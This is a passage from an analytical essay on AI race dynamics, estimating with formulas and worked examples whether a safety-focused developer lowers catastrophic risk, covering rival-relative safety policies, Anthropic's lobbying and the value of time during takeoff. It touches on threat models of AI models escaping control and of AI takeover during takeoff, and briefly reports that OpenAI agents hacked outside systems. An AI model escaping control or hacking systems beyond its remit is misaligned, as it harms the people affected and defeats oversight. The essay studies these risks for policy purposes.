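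The model of Armstrong and colleagues has no careful developer. All teams have the same enmity, so if everyone knows everyone's capability, any two winners with the same lead are equally safe, and the margin between them is zero. The obvious way to add a careful developer is to give it a lower enmity than its rivals. When two teams know each other's capabilities, this changes nothing if the careful team is ahead and determined to stay there. The enmity in Δ ÷ *e* is that of the second team, whose temptation to overtake limits how safe the leader can be.

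The result changes if the leader refuses to cut its safety, whatever the other teams do. Armstrong and colleagues don't discuss this, but it follows from their payoffs. Take two teams with an enmity of 1 and a lead of 0.1. If the leader commits to complete safety, the second team can win by giving up just over a tenth of its own safety, and has no reason to give up more. The careful developer is then certain to lose, but the risk of disaster is about 10% instead of 90%. With more than two teams the result is less clear, because the others could still cut safety to beat each other.

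### Measuring yourself against a rival

The model's teams cut safety because they want to win. Some AI companies have also written rules that would let them relax their safeguards if a rival's are weaker. In *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors*, Williams, Dreksler and colleagues (2025) studied the safety policies of 13 organisations for the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), a London nonprofit. As of October 2025, the policies of at least six (Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and Amazon) referred, explicitly or implicitly, to risk relative to competitors' models.

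Under its policy at the time, Anthropic might lower its own requirements if another developer reached a dangerous level of capability without equivalent safeguards, because the extra risk attributable to Anthropic "would be small". It promised that it would then acknowledge the overall risk and press the US government to act. OpenAI set stricter conditions for adjusting its own requirements. It would have to confirm rigorously that a rival had reached such a level without equivalent safeguards, judge that the adjustment would not meaningfully raise the overall risk of severe harm, announce the adjustment, and stay more protective than the rival.

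The other four were vaguer. Google DeepMind noted that some precautions do little good unless the whole industry adopts them. Meta's thresholds depended on whether its model would "uniquely enable" a catastrophe, which could exclude any catastrophe that a rival's model also makes possible. Microsoft and Amazon compared their models with what was already available, which might include competitors' models.

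Most of these provisions were fairly new. Anthropic's first policy, from 2023, had allowed something similar only in an extreme emergency and in consultation with the government. The first policies of OpenAI and Google DeepMind had no such provision. Companies have since revised their policies again. Reviewers for the Future of Life Institute found that four leading developers had weakened or dropped their pledges to pause, some by making the pledge depend on competitors. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) took this as a sign that voluntary safety rules were eroding before governments had replaced them with anything durable.

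The companies' reasoning has some merit, since a terrorist can turn to whichever capable model has the weakest safeguards. Williams and colleagues accept this intuition but say it holds only if the terrorist knows which model has the weakest safeguards, can easily switch to it, and gains nothing by combining it with a second poorly guarded model. They think the first two conditions are questionable and the third is unlikely to hold.

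The excuse that a rival has already created the danger is weaker still for loss of control. Williams and colleagues point out that if one model has a 1% chance of escaping control, adding a second such model could double the chance of an escape, and that several escaped models might make each other more dangerous. This is any-developer risk. The excuse works best under winner-only risk, when the rival is going to be first anyway, but in that case the careful developer's safeguards had no effect on the outcome.

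To apply such a rule properly, a company would also have to establish that its rival's model really is that capable and that the rival's safeguards really are weaker. Companies struggle to assess even their own models. They also keep some safeguards secret, so a rival can look more careless than it is. A company under competitive pressure has an incentive to believe that its rival is careless.

Williams and colleagues describe two ways standards could fall. A single careless company could cause the others to drop their safeguards quickly, so that the least responsible developer in effect sets the standard for everyone. Or many cuts, each too small to worry about, could add up. In the running example, five cuts that each add one point of risk would use up a third of the careful developer's 15-point margin. After each cut, the developer could still truthfully claim to be safer than its rivals.

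That last problem is central to the careful developer's case, which already rests on a comparison with a worse rival. If the developer also measures its precautions against that rival's, it can keep lowering them until very little of the margin is left, without ever violating its original principle. OpenAI's promise to stay more protective than the rival keeps the margin above zero, but a margin of half a point would satisfy it.

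### Which races does it win?

As before, only the margin in the races that a developer wins counts. Suppose it is 15 points when the developer is unhurried and 5 points in a close race, and that 80% of its wins come in close races. The margin that counts is then

20% × 15 + 80% × 5 = 7 points

With a 25% chance of being first, the careful developer lowers the world's risk by 1.75 points instead of 3.75.

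The figure of 80% could arise in two ways. Perhaps 80% of all possible races are close, and the developer wins a quarter of each kind. Competition has then reduced its margin, but the races it wins are typical of all races. Alternatively, only half of the races are close, and the developer wins 40% of those but just 10% of the unhurried ones. Its margin averaged over all races is then 10 points. Using that average would put the benefit at 2.5 points, but the actual benefit is 1.75. This is a selection effect, since the developer is more likely to win the races in which it cuts corners.

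A selection effect of this kind is likely if precautions take time. *To regulate or not* (2019) models a race in which developers need a certain number of steps to reach their goal. Those who ignore safety take the steps faster and save the resources that the others spend on it. If ignoring safety makes a developer one and a half times as fast, a project that takes 24 months with full precautions takes 16 without them. A careful developer would then need a head start of more than eight months to beat an equally able rival that had dropped its precautions. With a shorter lead, it would win mainly when it dropped some of its own precautions.

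*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (Fernández Domingos and Han, 2026) reports an experiment in which pairs of people played a simple race. In each round, a player chose either safe development, which moved them 1 step, or unsafe development, which moved them 1.5 steps and gave a higher immediate payoff. Each unsafe choice raised the risk that the player would suffer a setback if they won or tied. The maximum risk was 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the group. A race lasted at least five rounds and then had a 20% chance of ending after each further round.

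Winners tended to have played unsafe more often than losers, which is unsurprising because unsafe moves are faster. This is the selection effect on a small scale. Players often chose unsafe development, even when it could carry a 90% risk of a setback. They were also more likely to choose it if their opponent had just done so, with odds roughly 1.8 times as high.

These results deserve some caution. Fernández Domingos and Han preregistered two predictions, that a higher maximum risk would make people play safer and that a player's general attitude to risk would predict their choices. The data supported neither, and the findings about winners and opponents come from analyses they ran afterwards. The players also risked only their own winnings. People might be more careful if a mistake could kill everyone, though *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* warns that officials could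 come to tolerate a double-digit risk of losing control if falling behind a rival seemed unacceptable.

### What a large lead can pay for

Defenders of a careful developer can reply that its safety margin is larger in the races it wins, because a large lead gives it time for extra precautions. If 80% of its wins come in unhurried races, its margin when it wins is 13 points and the gain is 3.25 points. People who make this reply often conclude that a careful developer should get as far ahead as it can.

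The formula Δ ÷ *e* supports the first part of the reply, and the experiment supports it weakly. Players who were ahead tended to play safer than those who were behind. In the fullest analysis, each extra step of lead lowered the odds of an unsafe choice by about a quarter when both players had just played safe. But this result was barely statistically significant, and it was not significant when Fernández Domingos and Han left out how the player had behaved in the first round. A lead had no such effect on players who had just made an unsafe choice. So a lead may help a careful developer stay careful without making a careless one slow down.

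Under the bell-curve method for estimating the chance of being first, a delay for safety reduces a developer's chance less when its lead is large. Suppose a developer has one rival, and the standard deviation of the difference between their finishing dates is six months. If it leads by two months and spends both on extra precautions, its chance of being first falls from 63% to 50%. If it leads by twelve months and spends two on precautions, its chance falls only from 98% to 95%.

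Even the first of these trades could be worth making. If the developer's margin is 5 points before it spends two months on extra safety work, the trade breaks even if the margin rises to 6.3 points, and any larger rise is a gain. With the twelve-month lead, the trade breaks even at just over 5.1 points. It is unknown whether two months of work would achieve that much, but the required improvement is small in both cases.

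However, a developer can only use its lead to take precautions if it knows it has one. With an expected lead of two months and the same standard deviation, 69% of its wins would be by more than three months. But it has to choose its precautions before the finish, when it expects to be two months ahead and may be behind. The leading companies have recently traded first place about every seven weeks, and each has models that the others can't see. A careful developer might therefore rush until the end and learn only afterwards that it was eight months ahead.

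## Can a careful developer reduce risk without being first?

A careful developer that loses the race to build the decisive system will still have spent years hiring researchers, publishing safety methods, selling to customers and lobbying governments. If any of that makes the winner more careful, the developer has lowered the world's risk. This is the main objection to the claim that its safety margin matters only if it is first.

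A careful developer could reduce risk in several ways without being first. Rivals might adopt a safety method it has published, because using a finished method takes much less work than inventing one. They might copy its practices because recruits or customers prefer companies that follow them. Legislators might write those practices into law, partly because of the developer's evidence and lobbying. And a developer that sees a dangerous capability early can warn people while they still have time to prepare.

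All of these add a second term to the formula:

benefit = *q* × *m* + *b*

Here *b* is the number of percentage points by which the developer lowers overall risk through its influence on others. In the running example, the careful developer has a 25% chance of being first, and the risk is 15% if it is first and 30% if a rival is. Suppose its influence lowers the rivals' risk to 28%. There is a 75% chance that a rival is first, so *b* is 75% of 2 points, or 1.5 points. A law that lowered the risk from every developer's system by 2 points, including the careful developer's own, would lower overall risk by the full 2 points because it would apply whoever was first.

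| Rivals' risk with the careful developer in the race | Gap that an observer sees | *q* × *m* | *b* | Total benefit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 15 points | 3.75 points | 0 points | 3.75 points |
| 28% | 13 points | 3.75 points | 1.5 points | 5.25 points |
| 25% | 10 points | 3.75 points | 3.75 points | 7.5 points |
| 15% | 0 points | 3.75 points | 11.25 points | 15 points |

The margin *m* stays at 15 points in every row because it compares the careful developer with the rival that would have existed without it. Observers can see only the rival as improved by the developer's influence, so the more the developer influences its competitors, the less careful it looks beside them. In the last row, the rivals have copied everything and the developer no longer stands out as careful, yet it has done four times as much good as in the first row.

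A careful developer's influence on its rivals can still reduce risk if developers other than the first can also cause a catastrophe. For example, if a careful developer has a 15% chance of causing a catastrophe and its one rival has an independent 30% chance, the total risk is 40.5% regardless of who is first. If the careful developer's influence cuts the rival's risk to 25%, the total falls to 36.25%.

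A developer can also increase risk without being first. If it talks legislators out of a useful rule, it raises the risk no matter who builds the decisive system.

### The race to the top

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has long called this kind of influence a "race to the top". In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, published on November 30, Amodei (2026) explains that he means showing that responsible practices are possible and using market-like forces to spread them through the industry, not "rushing to build safe AI faster than others can build unsafe AI". On this account, the case for founding Anthropic rested largely on *b*. Coxon says his former colleagues believe that Anthropic has to get there first because nobody else will be as responsible. That argument rests on *q* × *m*. The two theories are compatible, but they imply different actions when the company falls behind.

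Amodei's main example is recruitment. Anthropic has recruited thousands of candidates, many of them attracted by some responsible practice. When such a candidate accepts, Amodei asks them to tell the companies they turned down that this practice was the reason. He writes that those companies almost always become much more interested in the practice after a few candidates tell them this. He has sometimes seen something similar with customers and the media.

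Thezvi likes the mechanism but worries that recruits' stated reasons may be misleading. Someone who wants a job at Anthropic has to fit its culture, so they may cite the practice even if it didn't affect their choice, which would give the other company a false impression of what recruits want. The effect on safety might still be good, but the influence could fade if the other company found that it was hiring just as well without the practice. Amodei also doesn't say how many practices spread this way or how many didn't.

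Karnofsky gave a fuller list of what a frontier company can do in his interview with Wiblin. He is hardly neutral, as he pointed out, since he is married to Anthropic's president as well as working there. His list has three strategies:

- Develop measures that reduce risk and are cheap enough for a competitive company to use, then get other companies to adopt them.
- Gain an advantage in recruitment, or elsewhere, from being responsible, so that competitors have to match it. They may then come up with measures of their own.
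- Tell the world what powerful models can do and how they behave, whatever competitors do.

He thought a company with the most powerful or most popular models was in a much better position to do all three. A few years earlier, he had not been sure that any company could stay competitive while prioritizing safety. He warned that Anthropic's success at both might not last.

Karnofsky modeled the first strategy on a campaign for farm animals. Open Philanthropy, which he used to run, funded advocates who asked grocers and fast-food chains to pledge to buy only cage-free eggs. A handful of protesters was often enough to get a pledge, and Karnofsky estimated compliance at around half or more. Laws would have achieved more but were far harder to pass. The campaign worked because the change was cheap for the companies and still helped the animals a good deal. He thought AI companies could take many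 similar measures.

This raises two problems for a careful developer. The advocates who won those pledges did not own an egg farm, so the example supports outside pressure at least as well as it supports joining the industry. And if only cheap measures spread, the strategy fails for any danger that is expensive to prevent. Karnofsky largely accepted the second point. He said the aim was to improve the situation, not to make it good, and that he saw no way to reach a low level of risk without government policy.

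### Safety from second place

Amodei thinks a company's influence on others depends partly on how far behind it is. In the November essay, he writes that the race to the top works better for the leading company, which can push others harder to improve, but still works to some extent from behind. He also admits that being ahead accelerates the whole field, a harm that has to be subtracted from the benefit.

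Nathan Calvin, an AI safety advocate, attributes a much blunter view to Anthropic. His list of company actions he found troubling includes Anthropic's comment that "you can't do safety from second place," which he says followed the White House accord of September 29, 2026, a voluntary agreement on AI safety between President Trump and six technology companies. Calvin doesn't name the speaker. thezvi reprinted the list with Amodei's reply, in which Amodei agreed that Anthropic could have handled this and two other items better.

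The remark may have been about countries. Associated Press' *Trump vows to never ‘stifle’ AI as leading executives urge caution* (2026) reports that on the day of the accord Trump described AI as a race between the United States and China, with a winner, a loser and no "second place". Amodei used similar language outside the White House that day, saying that "whoever wins AI, wins" and that "we can win safe", according to NDTV Profit's *'Incredible Benefits' To 'Real Risks'* (2026). If the comment meant that America can't make AI safe if it is behind China, it has no bearing on whether Anthropic needs to be ahead of OpenAI.

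Applied to companies, the remark means that *b* is zero for everyone except the leader, which Amodei's essay contradicts. In his reply to Calvin, he wrote that the race to the top is "hugely more effective" for a company at the frontier, and a company in a close second place is at the frontier. Thezvi concludes that Anthropic could run its race to the top from second or joint first place.

The formula partly supports this. Rivals' improvements count only when rivals win, so each point of improvement reduces overall risk more when the developer that prompted it is unlikely to be first. Suppose a leader with a 40% chance of being first gets its rivals to cut their risk by 3 points. Its *b* is 60% of 3, or 1.8 points. A follower with a 10% chance gets the same 1.8 points if its rivals cut their risk by only 2 points, a third less. If both have a 15-point margin, the leader still does more good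 overall, because its *q* × *m* is 6 points and the follower's is 1.5, but that comparison leaves out whatever the leader's position adds to the pace of the field.

There is also historical evidence against the remark. The best-known case of rivals following Anthropic's lead began in September 2023, when OpenAI's GPT-4 was clearly ahead of Anthropic's best model.

### Did rivals follow?

In September 2023, Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy, which defined levels of dangerous capability and the safeguards each would require. OpenAI published its Preparedness Framework in December 2023, and Google DeepMind published its Frontier Safety Framework in May 2024. Under all three, the company tests its models for dangerous capabilities and promises stronger safeguards when a model reaches a threshold.

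The order of events fits imitation, but OpenAI and Google also had other influences. The British government asked leading developers to set out their safety policies before its AI summit in November 2023. In May 2024, at a second summit in Seoul, sixteen companies promised governments that they would publish such frameworks. METR, which trains no frontier models, had helped to develop the idea. Without Anthropic, OpenAI and Google would probably have published something similar, perhaps later and perhaps with weaker commitments.

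A developer should take credit only for the difference it made. If frameworks lowered rivals' risk by 2 points in the running example, *b* appears to be 1.5 points. But if there was a 75% chance that equally good frameworks would have appeared at the same time anyway, the expected credit is under 0.4 points. The 2 points and the 75% are both invented, and nobody has good evidence for either.

Companies can also follow one another in weakening their safety commitments. Calvin's list includes Anthropic's 2026 revision of its policy, which dropped its unilateral commitment to slow down or stop when it could not give enough assurance about risk. Amodei defends the change as necessary for flexibility. Other leading developers weakened their pledges too. It would be unfair to blame Anthropic for that, since they were all under competitive pressure. But if common pressures explain why the pledges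 weakened, they might also explain why the frameworks appeared in the first place.

Published research has a similar problem. In October 2023 Anthropic researchers showed that a tool called a sparse autoencoder could separate the internal activity of a small language model into parts that people can interpret. A few weeks earlier, researchers outside the large companies had published a very similar result, using small models that anyone can download. OpenAI and Google DeepMind built much larger sparse autoencoders the following year. Anthropic's thorough study and well-known name probably helped the method spread, but the field would have had it without Anthropic.

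The most recent case is embedded evaluators, outsiders who work inside a company with access like an employee's. Amodei committed Anthropic to hosting them in September 2026, and OpenAI then made the same commitment. The White House accord followed, recommending that companies use independent auditors. Associated Press' *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to ‘self-police’ AI development* notes that the companies were already taking some of the accord's steps or had promised to. This looks like voluntary practice turning into a public standard within weeks.

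Companies also had other reasons to act that month. OpenAI's agents had hacked outside systems, and Coxon's resignation had put the risk of extinction in the news. *Trump backs independent AI audits in shift toward stronger safety measures* (Eastland, 2026) cites a poll in which more than seven in ten voters preferred candidates who backed stricter AI guardrails, with elections five weeks away. According to *Trump advisers meet Anthropic executive over AI safety* (The Straits Times), OpenAI's policy chief said on September 15 that his company had been discussing safety with Anthropic and Google DeepMind for several weeks, so those talks began before Amodei published his call for evaluators on September 12. Amodei's call may have determined the form of OpenAI's promise, but OpenAI would probably have promised something without it.

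The version that spread was also weaker than what Amodei first proposed. In thezvi's view, the companies have let evaluators in but not given them the full access that "employee-like" implies, partly to protect trade secrets. The accord is weaker still. Homeland Security News Wire's *Trump’s AI Safety Pact Is Toothless. But There Is a Path Forward* points out that the signatories "believe" each company "should" adopt the controls, which binds nobody, and compares the accord with the voluntary commitments the Biden administration obtained in 2023.

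Some of Anthropic's practices haven't spread at all. In his reply to Calvin, Amodei lists sacrifices the company made for safety, and a few of them are evidence against a strong race to the top. Anthropic's filters against biological weapons block so many harmless questions that biologists joke about them, and competitors sometimes win customers by advertising that their models are more permissive. Amodei also believes that Anthropic was the first frontier company to stop selling to firms under Chinese control, and is still the only one.

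The practices that rivals copied were fairly cheap and had the support of governments or the public. The ones they ignored reduced sales, and nobody was forcing rivals to adopt them. Karnofsky's theory predicts this pattern, since he expects only cheap measures to spread, but so does the critics' theory that common pressure explains most of the convergence. Rivals can easily copy a cheap measure, but they might well have adopted it anyway. The best candidates for a large *b* are measures that are expensive to invent but cheap to use, because rivals would otherwise have gone without them for longer.

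Some critics think Anthropic's own standard is too low, so they would not be satisfied even if rivals copied it perfectly. Thezvi considers its "top" woefully inadequate, and argues that by racing towards superintelligence in order to lead the race to the top, Anthropic induces others to run both races. If Anthropic's risk really were 15%, rivals who matched it exactly would still leave the world with a 15% chance of catastrophe. That outcome appears as a success in the table because the table measures improvement rather than safety.

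### From practice to law

A law can reach companies that would never copy a competitor voluntarily. Anthropic has tried to influence several, with mixed results.

In June 2025 Republicans in Congress proposed to stop states from regulating AI for ten years. Quartz's *Anthropic's CEO has a problem with the GOP's push* reports that Amodei opposed this in the New York Times and asked for a national transparency standard instead. The Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the ban. Because the vote was so lopsided and Republicans such as Marjorie Taylor Greene already opposed the measure, Anthropic probably deserves little of the credit.

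Anthropic has a better claim to have influenced California's Senate Bill 53, a 2025 law on AI company transparency and whistleblower protection. The Decoder's *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei backs President Trump on AI policy* describes Anthropic as the only major AI company that openly supported the bill, and mentions reports that OpenAI had used legal threats against supporters. Amodei says that Anthropic played a key role and argued for a stronger version than the one that passed. Support from a frontier developer weakens the usual complaint that a rule would be impossible to follow. But state senator Scott Wiener had been working on such legislation since before the governor vetoed his stronger bill in 2024, and Anthropic endorsed SB 53 only a few weeks before it became law. Some version might well have passed without the endorsement, though the governor might have vetoed that one too.

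The law also shows that a voluntary practice can weaken when it becomes a legal requirement. SB 53 makes large developers publish a safety framework, much as Anthropic had been doing voluntarily. Calvin complains that Anthropic then became the first company to comply by writing a separate, weaker framework, one with no binding rules on how it uses models internally. Amodei defends this too as a matter of flexibility. As a result, the law now requires less of Anthropic than the company promises in its voluntary policy, and other companies can also write weaker frameworks to comply.

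On other bills, Anthropic's lobbying has pushed towards weaker rules. It asked for Wiener's 2024 bill to be changed to limit California's power to sue a developer before any harm occurred. It got some of the changes it wanted and then said that the bill's benefits probably outweighed its drawbacks, but the governor vetoed it. In 2025 Jack Clark, Anthropic's policy head, criticised New York's proposed RAISE Act, partly because multi-million-dollar fines for minor violations might endanger smaller companies. The bill's author called this misleading. The bill covered only companies that spent over $100 million on computing power for their final training runs, and courts usually reserve maximum fines for severe violations.

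The fiercest criticism came in autumn 2026, after the leak of a draft federal bill that Anthropic had shared with congressional offices. Thezvi's *Leaked Anthropic Draft AI Regulatory Bill Is Unacceptable and Troubling* compared the draft with the FRONTIER Act, a bill already before Congress. Anthropic's version had stronger transparency rules but weaker enforcement, and it would have overridden more state law. Thezvi doubted that passing it would be safer than doing nothing. But Charlie Bullock, who researches AI law, thought the draft was reasonable and that Anthropic deserved some credit for proposing a bill at all. He also thought the weaker enforcement might be justified, because a president who disliked an AI company could abuse emergency powers to shut it down. The Pentagon had already blacklisted Anthropic, so the concern is real, but it involves the company's own position as well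 as safety.

Anthropic's head of federal affairs, Anthony Cimino, replied that the draft did not contain everything the company wanted, and promised to make clearer that states would keep an important role. thezvi answered in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling* that Congress learns from a draft bill what its sponsor will settle for. Two months later, Amodei wrote that any federal law should mainly set a minimum standard, with states free to go further in most areas. His November proposals included giving the government authority to block unsafe models. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* (2026) judged them more detailed than those of OpenAI, Google, Microsoft and xAI. It also quotes a congressman who thinks slowing down is not enough and wants to ban superintelligent AI.

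Anthropic's overall influence on law is therefore the sum of its helpful and harmful effects. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that its support raised SB 53's chance of passing by 20 percentage points, and that the law lowers everyone's risk by 1 point. That support then lowered expected risk by 0.2 points. If its draft bill had raised the chance of Congress overriding state laws by 10 percentage points, and those laws lowered risk by 2 points, the bill would have cancelled that benefit, so a company's best-known endorsement is a poor measure of its overall effect.

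### An early look at danger

Anthropic's Mythos models are the best example of a developer warning others about a dangerous capability. By Amodei's account, the company had models of this class in February 2026 but did not make them generally available until June. In between, it gave a limited set of partners access so they could find and fix weaknesses in their software before anyone could buy a model able to exploit them. He says that many companies secured their systems in time, and that Anthropic probably lost much of a several-month lead by waiting.

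The warning also reached the government. Trump had revoked his predecessor's order on safety testing on his first day in office. Platformer's *The Trump administration's AI doomer moment* attributes the administration's change of position to Mythos, which was good enough at developing cyberattacks that officials saw a risk to national security. The White House then opposed Anthropic's plan to expand access to the model from about 50 companies to 120. In *Government control of AI has begun*, Hashim suggests this may have been the first time the government had to decide who gets a dangerous AI capability, and complains that officials were making up the rules as they went.

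If Anthropic was only several months ahead, another company would have built something similar later in the year. Officials would then have been just as alarmed, so the warning brought their reaction forward by months at most. But the order still mattered, because if a less careful company had got there first and released its model immediately, the partners would have had no time to prepare, and Anthropic could not have given them that time from second place.

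This supports the "second place" remark better than the evidence about recruits or safety frameworks does. But it concerns being first to a particular dangerous capability, and a company can do that without building the decisive system. The warning also has a drawback, because Anthropic could give it only by creating the capability, and the demonstration showed competitors what was possible.

### What an institute could do instead

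Only the part of *b* that depends on building frontier models can justify a careful developer's decision to build them. Suppose a company's influence is worth 1.5 points, and the same people could achieve 1 point at an institute that studies AI without building it. Then only the remaining half point counts as a reason to build frontier models.

Much safety research, including the development of sparse autoencoders, doesn't need the largest models. Research institutes can work on open-weight models and publish what they find. They are at a disadvantage when a dangerous behaviour appears only in the most capable systems, or when they need to find out whether a safeguard is cheap enough to run for millions of customers. A company that sells a model with the safeguard switched on can show that it is affordable in practice, which a laboratory study can't do.

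Recruitment pressure has to come from a company that competes for the same people. An institute can hire a researcher away from OpenAI, but OpenAI would not think it had to match the institute's safety practices to keep its customers. Outsiders can apply pressure in other ways, such as public grades, protests and campaigns like the one Karnofsky's egg advocates ran.

Lawmakers want to hear from companies that build frontier AI, but they also know what those companies stand to gain. In October 2025, Clark's essay about the need to take AI's dangers seriously set off what Axios' *New AI battle* (2025) called a war of words with the White House. David Sacks, Trump's AI adviser, accused Anthropic of "regulatory capture", meaning that it was using frightening claims to get rules that would hold back smaller competitors. An institute with nothing to sell is less open to that charge, but Eastland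 reports that Trump's officials distrusted independent evaluators too, because many had ties to effective altruism, a movement whose supporters often favour slower AI development. Karnofsky counted neutrality among the main things non-profits offer, and gave his own lack of it as a reason for joining a company.

Customers and investors pay for Anthropic's safety research, and most of them would not donate the same sums to an institute. The half point in the example assumes that the same people would have similar resources outside the company, which favors the institute in the comparison. It favors the institute less if many of those people would have found other funding, or if the company's own needs take up most of their time.

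An institute depends on the companies most for early warning. METR could report on Anthropic's unreleased models only because Anthropic gave it access, and then only with redactions. A careful developer that volunteers access is useful as long as access is voluntary. Amodei now wants a law requiring embedded evaluators at frontier companies. Such a law would let an institute see dangerous capabilities early at all of them, including those that would never have invited it.

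## How much acceleration would cancel the benefit?

A careful developer that gets its rivals to copy its safety methods may still do harm if its work also makes dangerous systems arrive sooner, because everyone then has less time to learn how to make them safe. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* warns that a race would also divert money from safety research, make it harder for the United States and China to cooperate on that research, and perhaps tempt programmers to loosen restraints.

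Critics point to an asymmetry, since time lost by the whole field adds risk in every future, but the safety margin helps only where the developer is first. In the terms used so far,

change in risk = (*a* × *s*) − (*q* × *m*) − *b*

Here *a* is the acceleration in months and *s* is the risk that each lost month adds. The rest is the developer's benefit, as before: *q* × *m* from being first and *b* from influencing others. The harm and the benefit are equal when

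break-even acceleration = (*q* × *m* + *b*) ÷ *s*

Suppose the developer's safety margin is 15 points, each month lost to acceleration adds 0.5 points of risk, and the developer has no influence on anyone else. If it has a 25% chance of being first, 7.5 months of acceleration would cancel the benefit. If it has a 10% chance, 3 months would. If the developer with the 25% chance also lowers risk by 1 point through its influence, it would take 9.5 months. But if that developer has no influence and a margin of only 5 points, which is easier to defend for today's leading companies, 2.5 months would be enough.

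### What is a month worth?

The 0.5, like the 15, is hypothetical. Nobody has measured how much harm a lost month does, and people disagree about whether it is harmful on balance.

Sarah Kreps argues in Perry World House's collection *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025) that the danger comes largely from the long, ambiguous period before AGI, when states are more likely to miscalculate. On that view, reaching AGI sooner could make the world more stable. The same collection includes a paper called "Unbridled AI Competition Invites Disaster".

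Some people also think that slow early progress makes later progress more dangerous, because chips keep piling up and capability may jump suddenly once developers learn to use them all. Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher who worked at OpenAI in its early years, thinks in hindsight that this effect was real. He guesses that it outweighs all the extra work the AI safety community would have done if progress had been slower.

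Others think time will be extremely valuable later, once AI does most AI research. The AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* gives a worked example of this period, called takeoff, which starts when AI can do all the coding and ends when AI beats top human experts at virtually every intellectual task. In the example, takeoff at full speed lasts 18 months and carries a 75% chance that AI irreversibly takes over. If the government capped the risk each company could run, the chance might fall to about 40% while the United States stayed ahead of China. The AI Futures Project offers these numbers "for the sake of example" and says it is highly uncertain about them.

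In the project's view, the United States has room to slow down for about a year. Spread over 12 months, the 35-point reduction comes to 2.9 points a month. But some of that reduction would come from a cap on risk pushing companies to use safer designs and withdraw systems that misbehave, so the extra time alone must account for less than 2.9 points a month in this example.

Gan uses the same figures in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, which presents the model of competing labs mentioned earlier. Each lab divides its computing power among capability research, safety research and customers. Safety research builds up knowledge that makes every later system less dangerous. The danger comes partly from having capable systems in use, and partly from training stronger ones whose properties nobody knows yet. An extra month therefore helps because labs know more before they build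 each stronger system, but it also hurts because the world spends longer exposed to the systems it already has.

Gan adds up the danger over the whole takeoff as a cumulative hazard, *H*, and converts it into a probability:

probability of catastrophe = 1 − e⁻ᴴ

When the labs race at full speed, one more month lowers *H* by 0.083. Extra knowledge lowers it by about 0.108, and extra exposure raises it by about 0.026 (the discrepancy comes from rounding). In this scenario the world has a 25% chance of coming through safely, and the extra month raises that chance by about 2.1 percentage points (25% of 0.083). Gan also fits the model to a 25% chance of catastrophe. In that case, a month lowers *H* by 0.017 and raises the chance of coming through safely by about 1.3 points.

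The next table shows how the value of a month changes as labs slow down in the 75% scenario. The last column is the drop in risk from the row above, divided by the number of extra months.

| Share of computing power spent on capability research | Length of takeoff | Chance of catastrophe | Points removed per extra month |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 14.6 months | 81.4% | |
| 50% | 18 months | 75% | 1.9 |
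| 25% | 22.1 months | 65.9% | 2.2 |
| 7.7% | 30 months | 47% | 2.4 |
| 0.33% | 55 months | 11.8% | 1.4 |
| 0.06% | 69 months | 5.8% | 0.4 |

Extra time helps a lot while the labs are still hurrying, and much less once takeoff already lasts several years. Whether it helps or hurts depends on how much people learn. If safety research taught people nothing, an extra month would only add exposure, and faster development would be safer. An extra month also helps less when takeoff is shorter. If the full-speed period lasts 9 months instead of 18, an extra month lowers *H* by only about 0.046, because the same total danger is spread over half the time, which makes each month of exposure more dangerous.

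These figures illustrate a scenario and are not estimates of real risks. The 75% and 40% come from the AI Futures Project's example, and Gan chose to treat the 40% as the result of a 12-month pause. Still, the figures show what the break-even acceleration would be if time during takeoff is as valuable as some people think. The table keeps the hypothetical 15-point margin and assumes no influence on others.

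| Cost of a lost month | Break-even at *q* = 10% | At *q* = 25% | At *q* = 40% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 points (running example) | 3 months | 7.5 months | 12 months |
| 1.3 points (Gan, 25% scenario) | 1.2 months | 2.9 months | 4.6 months |
| 2.1 points (Gan, 75% scenario) | 0.7 months | 1.8 months | 2.9 months |

The last row somewhat understates the benefit of a careful developer. If a rival's system had a 75% chance of causing a catastrophe, a developer with half that risk would have a margin of 37.5 percentage points, not 15. With a 25% chance of being first, it would break even at about four and a half months of acceleration. A more dangerous technology increases the harm from haste, but it also increases the amount of risk a careful developer can remove.

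The effect of acceleration depends heavily on when the lost months fall. The AI Futures Project thinks it is most important to slow down late in takeoff, when haste is most dangerous and AI systems are capable enough to help with alignment. Its members disagree about slowing sharply today, partly because they have different forecasts of when takeoff will start. Some think it would clearly do good, while others think it would be neutral or only slightly good. So they might agree that a month during takeoff is worth a point or more and still disagree about whether a month in 2026 is worth anything.

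The acceleration that critics blame on careful developers has so far all happened before takeoff. Suppose a developer shortens the period before takeoff by six months, losing 0.1 points for each, and shortens takeoff itself by one month, losing 2 points. The total loss is 2.6 points, mostly from the takeoff month. With a 25% chance of being first and a 15-point margin, the developer would still do slightly more good than harm, but not if it shortened takeoff by two months.

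A developer could also try to make up for lost time by getting labs to do more safety research each month. *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan, 2026) examines a lab that moves computing power from customers to safety research, mostly early in takeoff. This cuts the chance of catastrophe from 75% to 51%, or from 25% to 14% in the milder scenario, without delaying any capability. In the racing model, takeoff would have to last about ten months longer to cut the chance from 75% to 51%. A careful developer that persuaded the whole industry to shift computing power this way could therefore offset a lot of acceleration.

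But customers pay for the computing power, so a company in a close race may not want to take it from them. Competing labs also use some of the added safety to go faster. Gan finds that when safety research becomes more productive, this speedup cancels roughly 26–34% of the reduction in risk.

### When the chance of being first cancels out

The break-even formula has separate inputs for the chance of being first and the acceleration. In practice, a developer usually raises its chance of being first by building more capable frontier systems, which also makes the decisive system arrive sooner.

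The link is easiest to see if each developer has a fixed monthly chance of building the decisive system. Call the expected wait without the careful developer *T*. If the careful developer adds its own monthly chance and changes nothing else, the expected wait shrinks by the fraction *q*. For example, if rivals would take 48 months on average and the careful developer has a 25% chance of beating them, the expected wait falls to 36 months. So

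*a* = *q* × *T*

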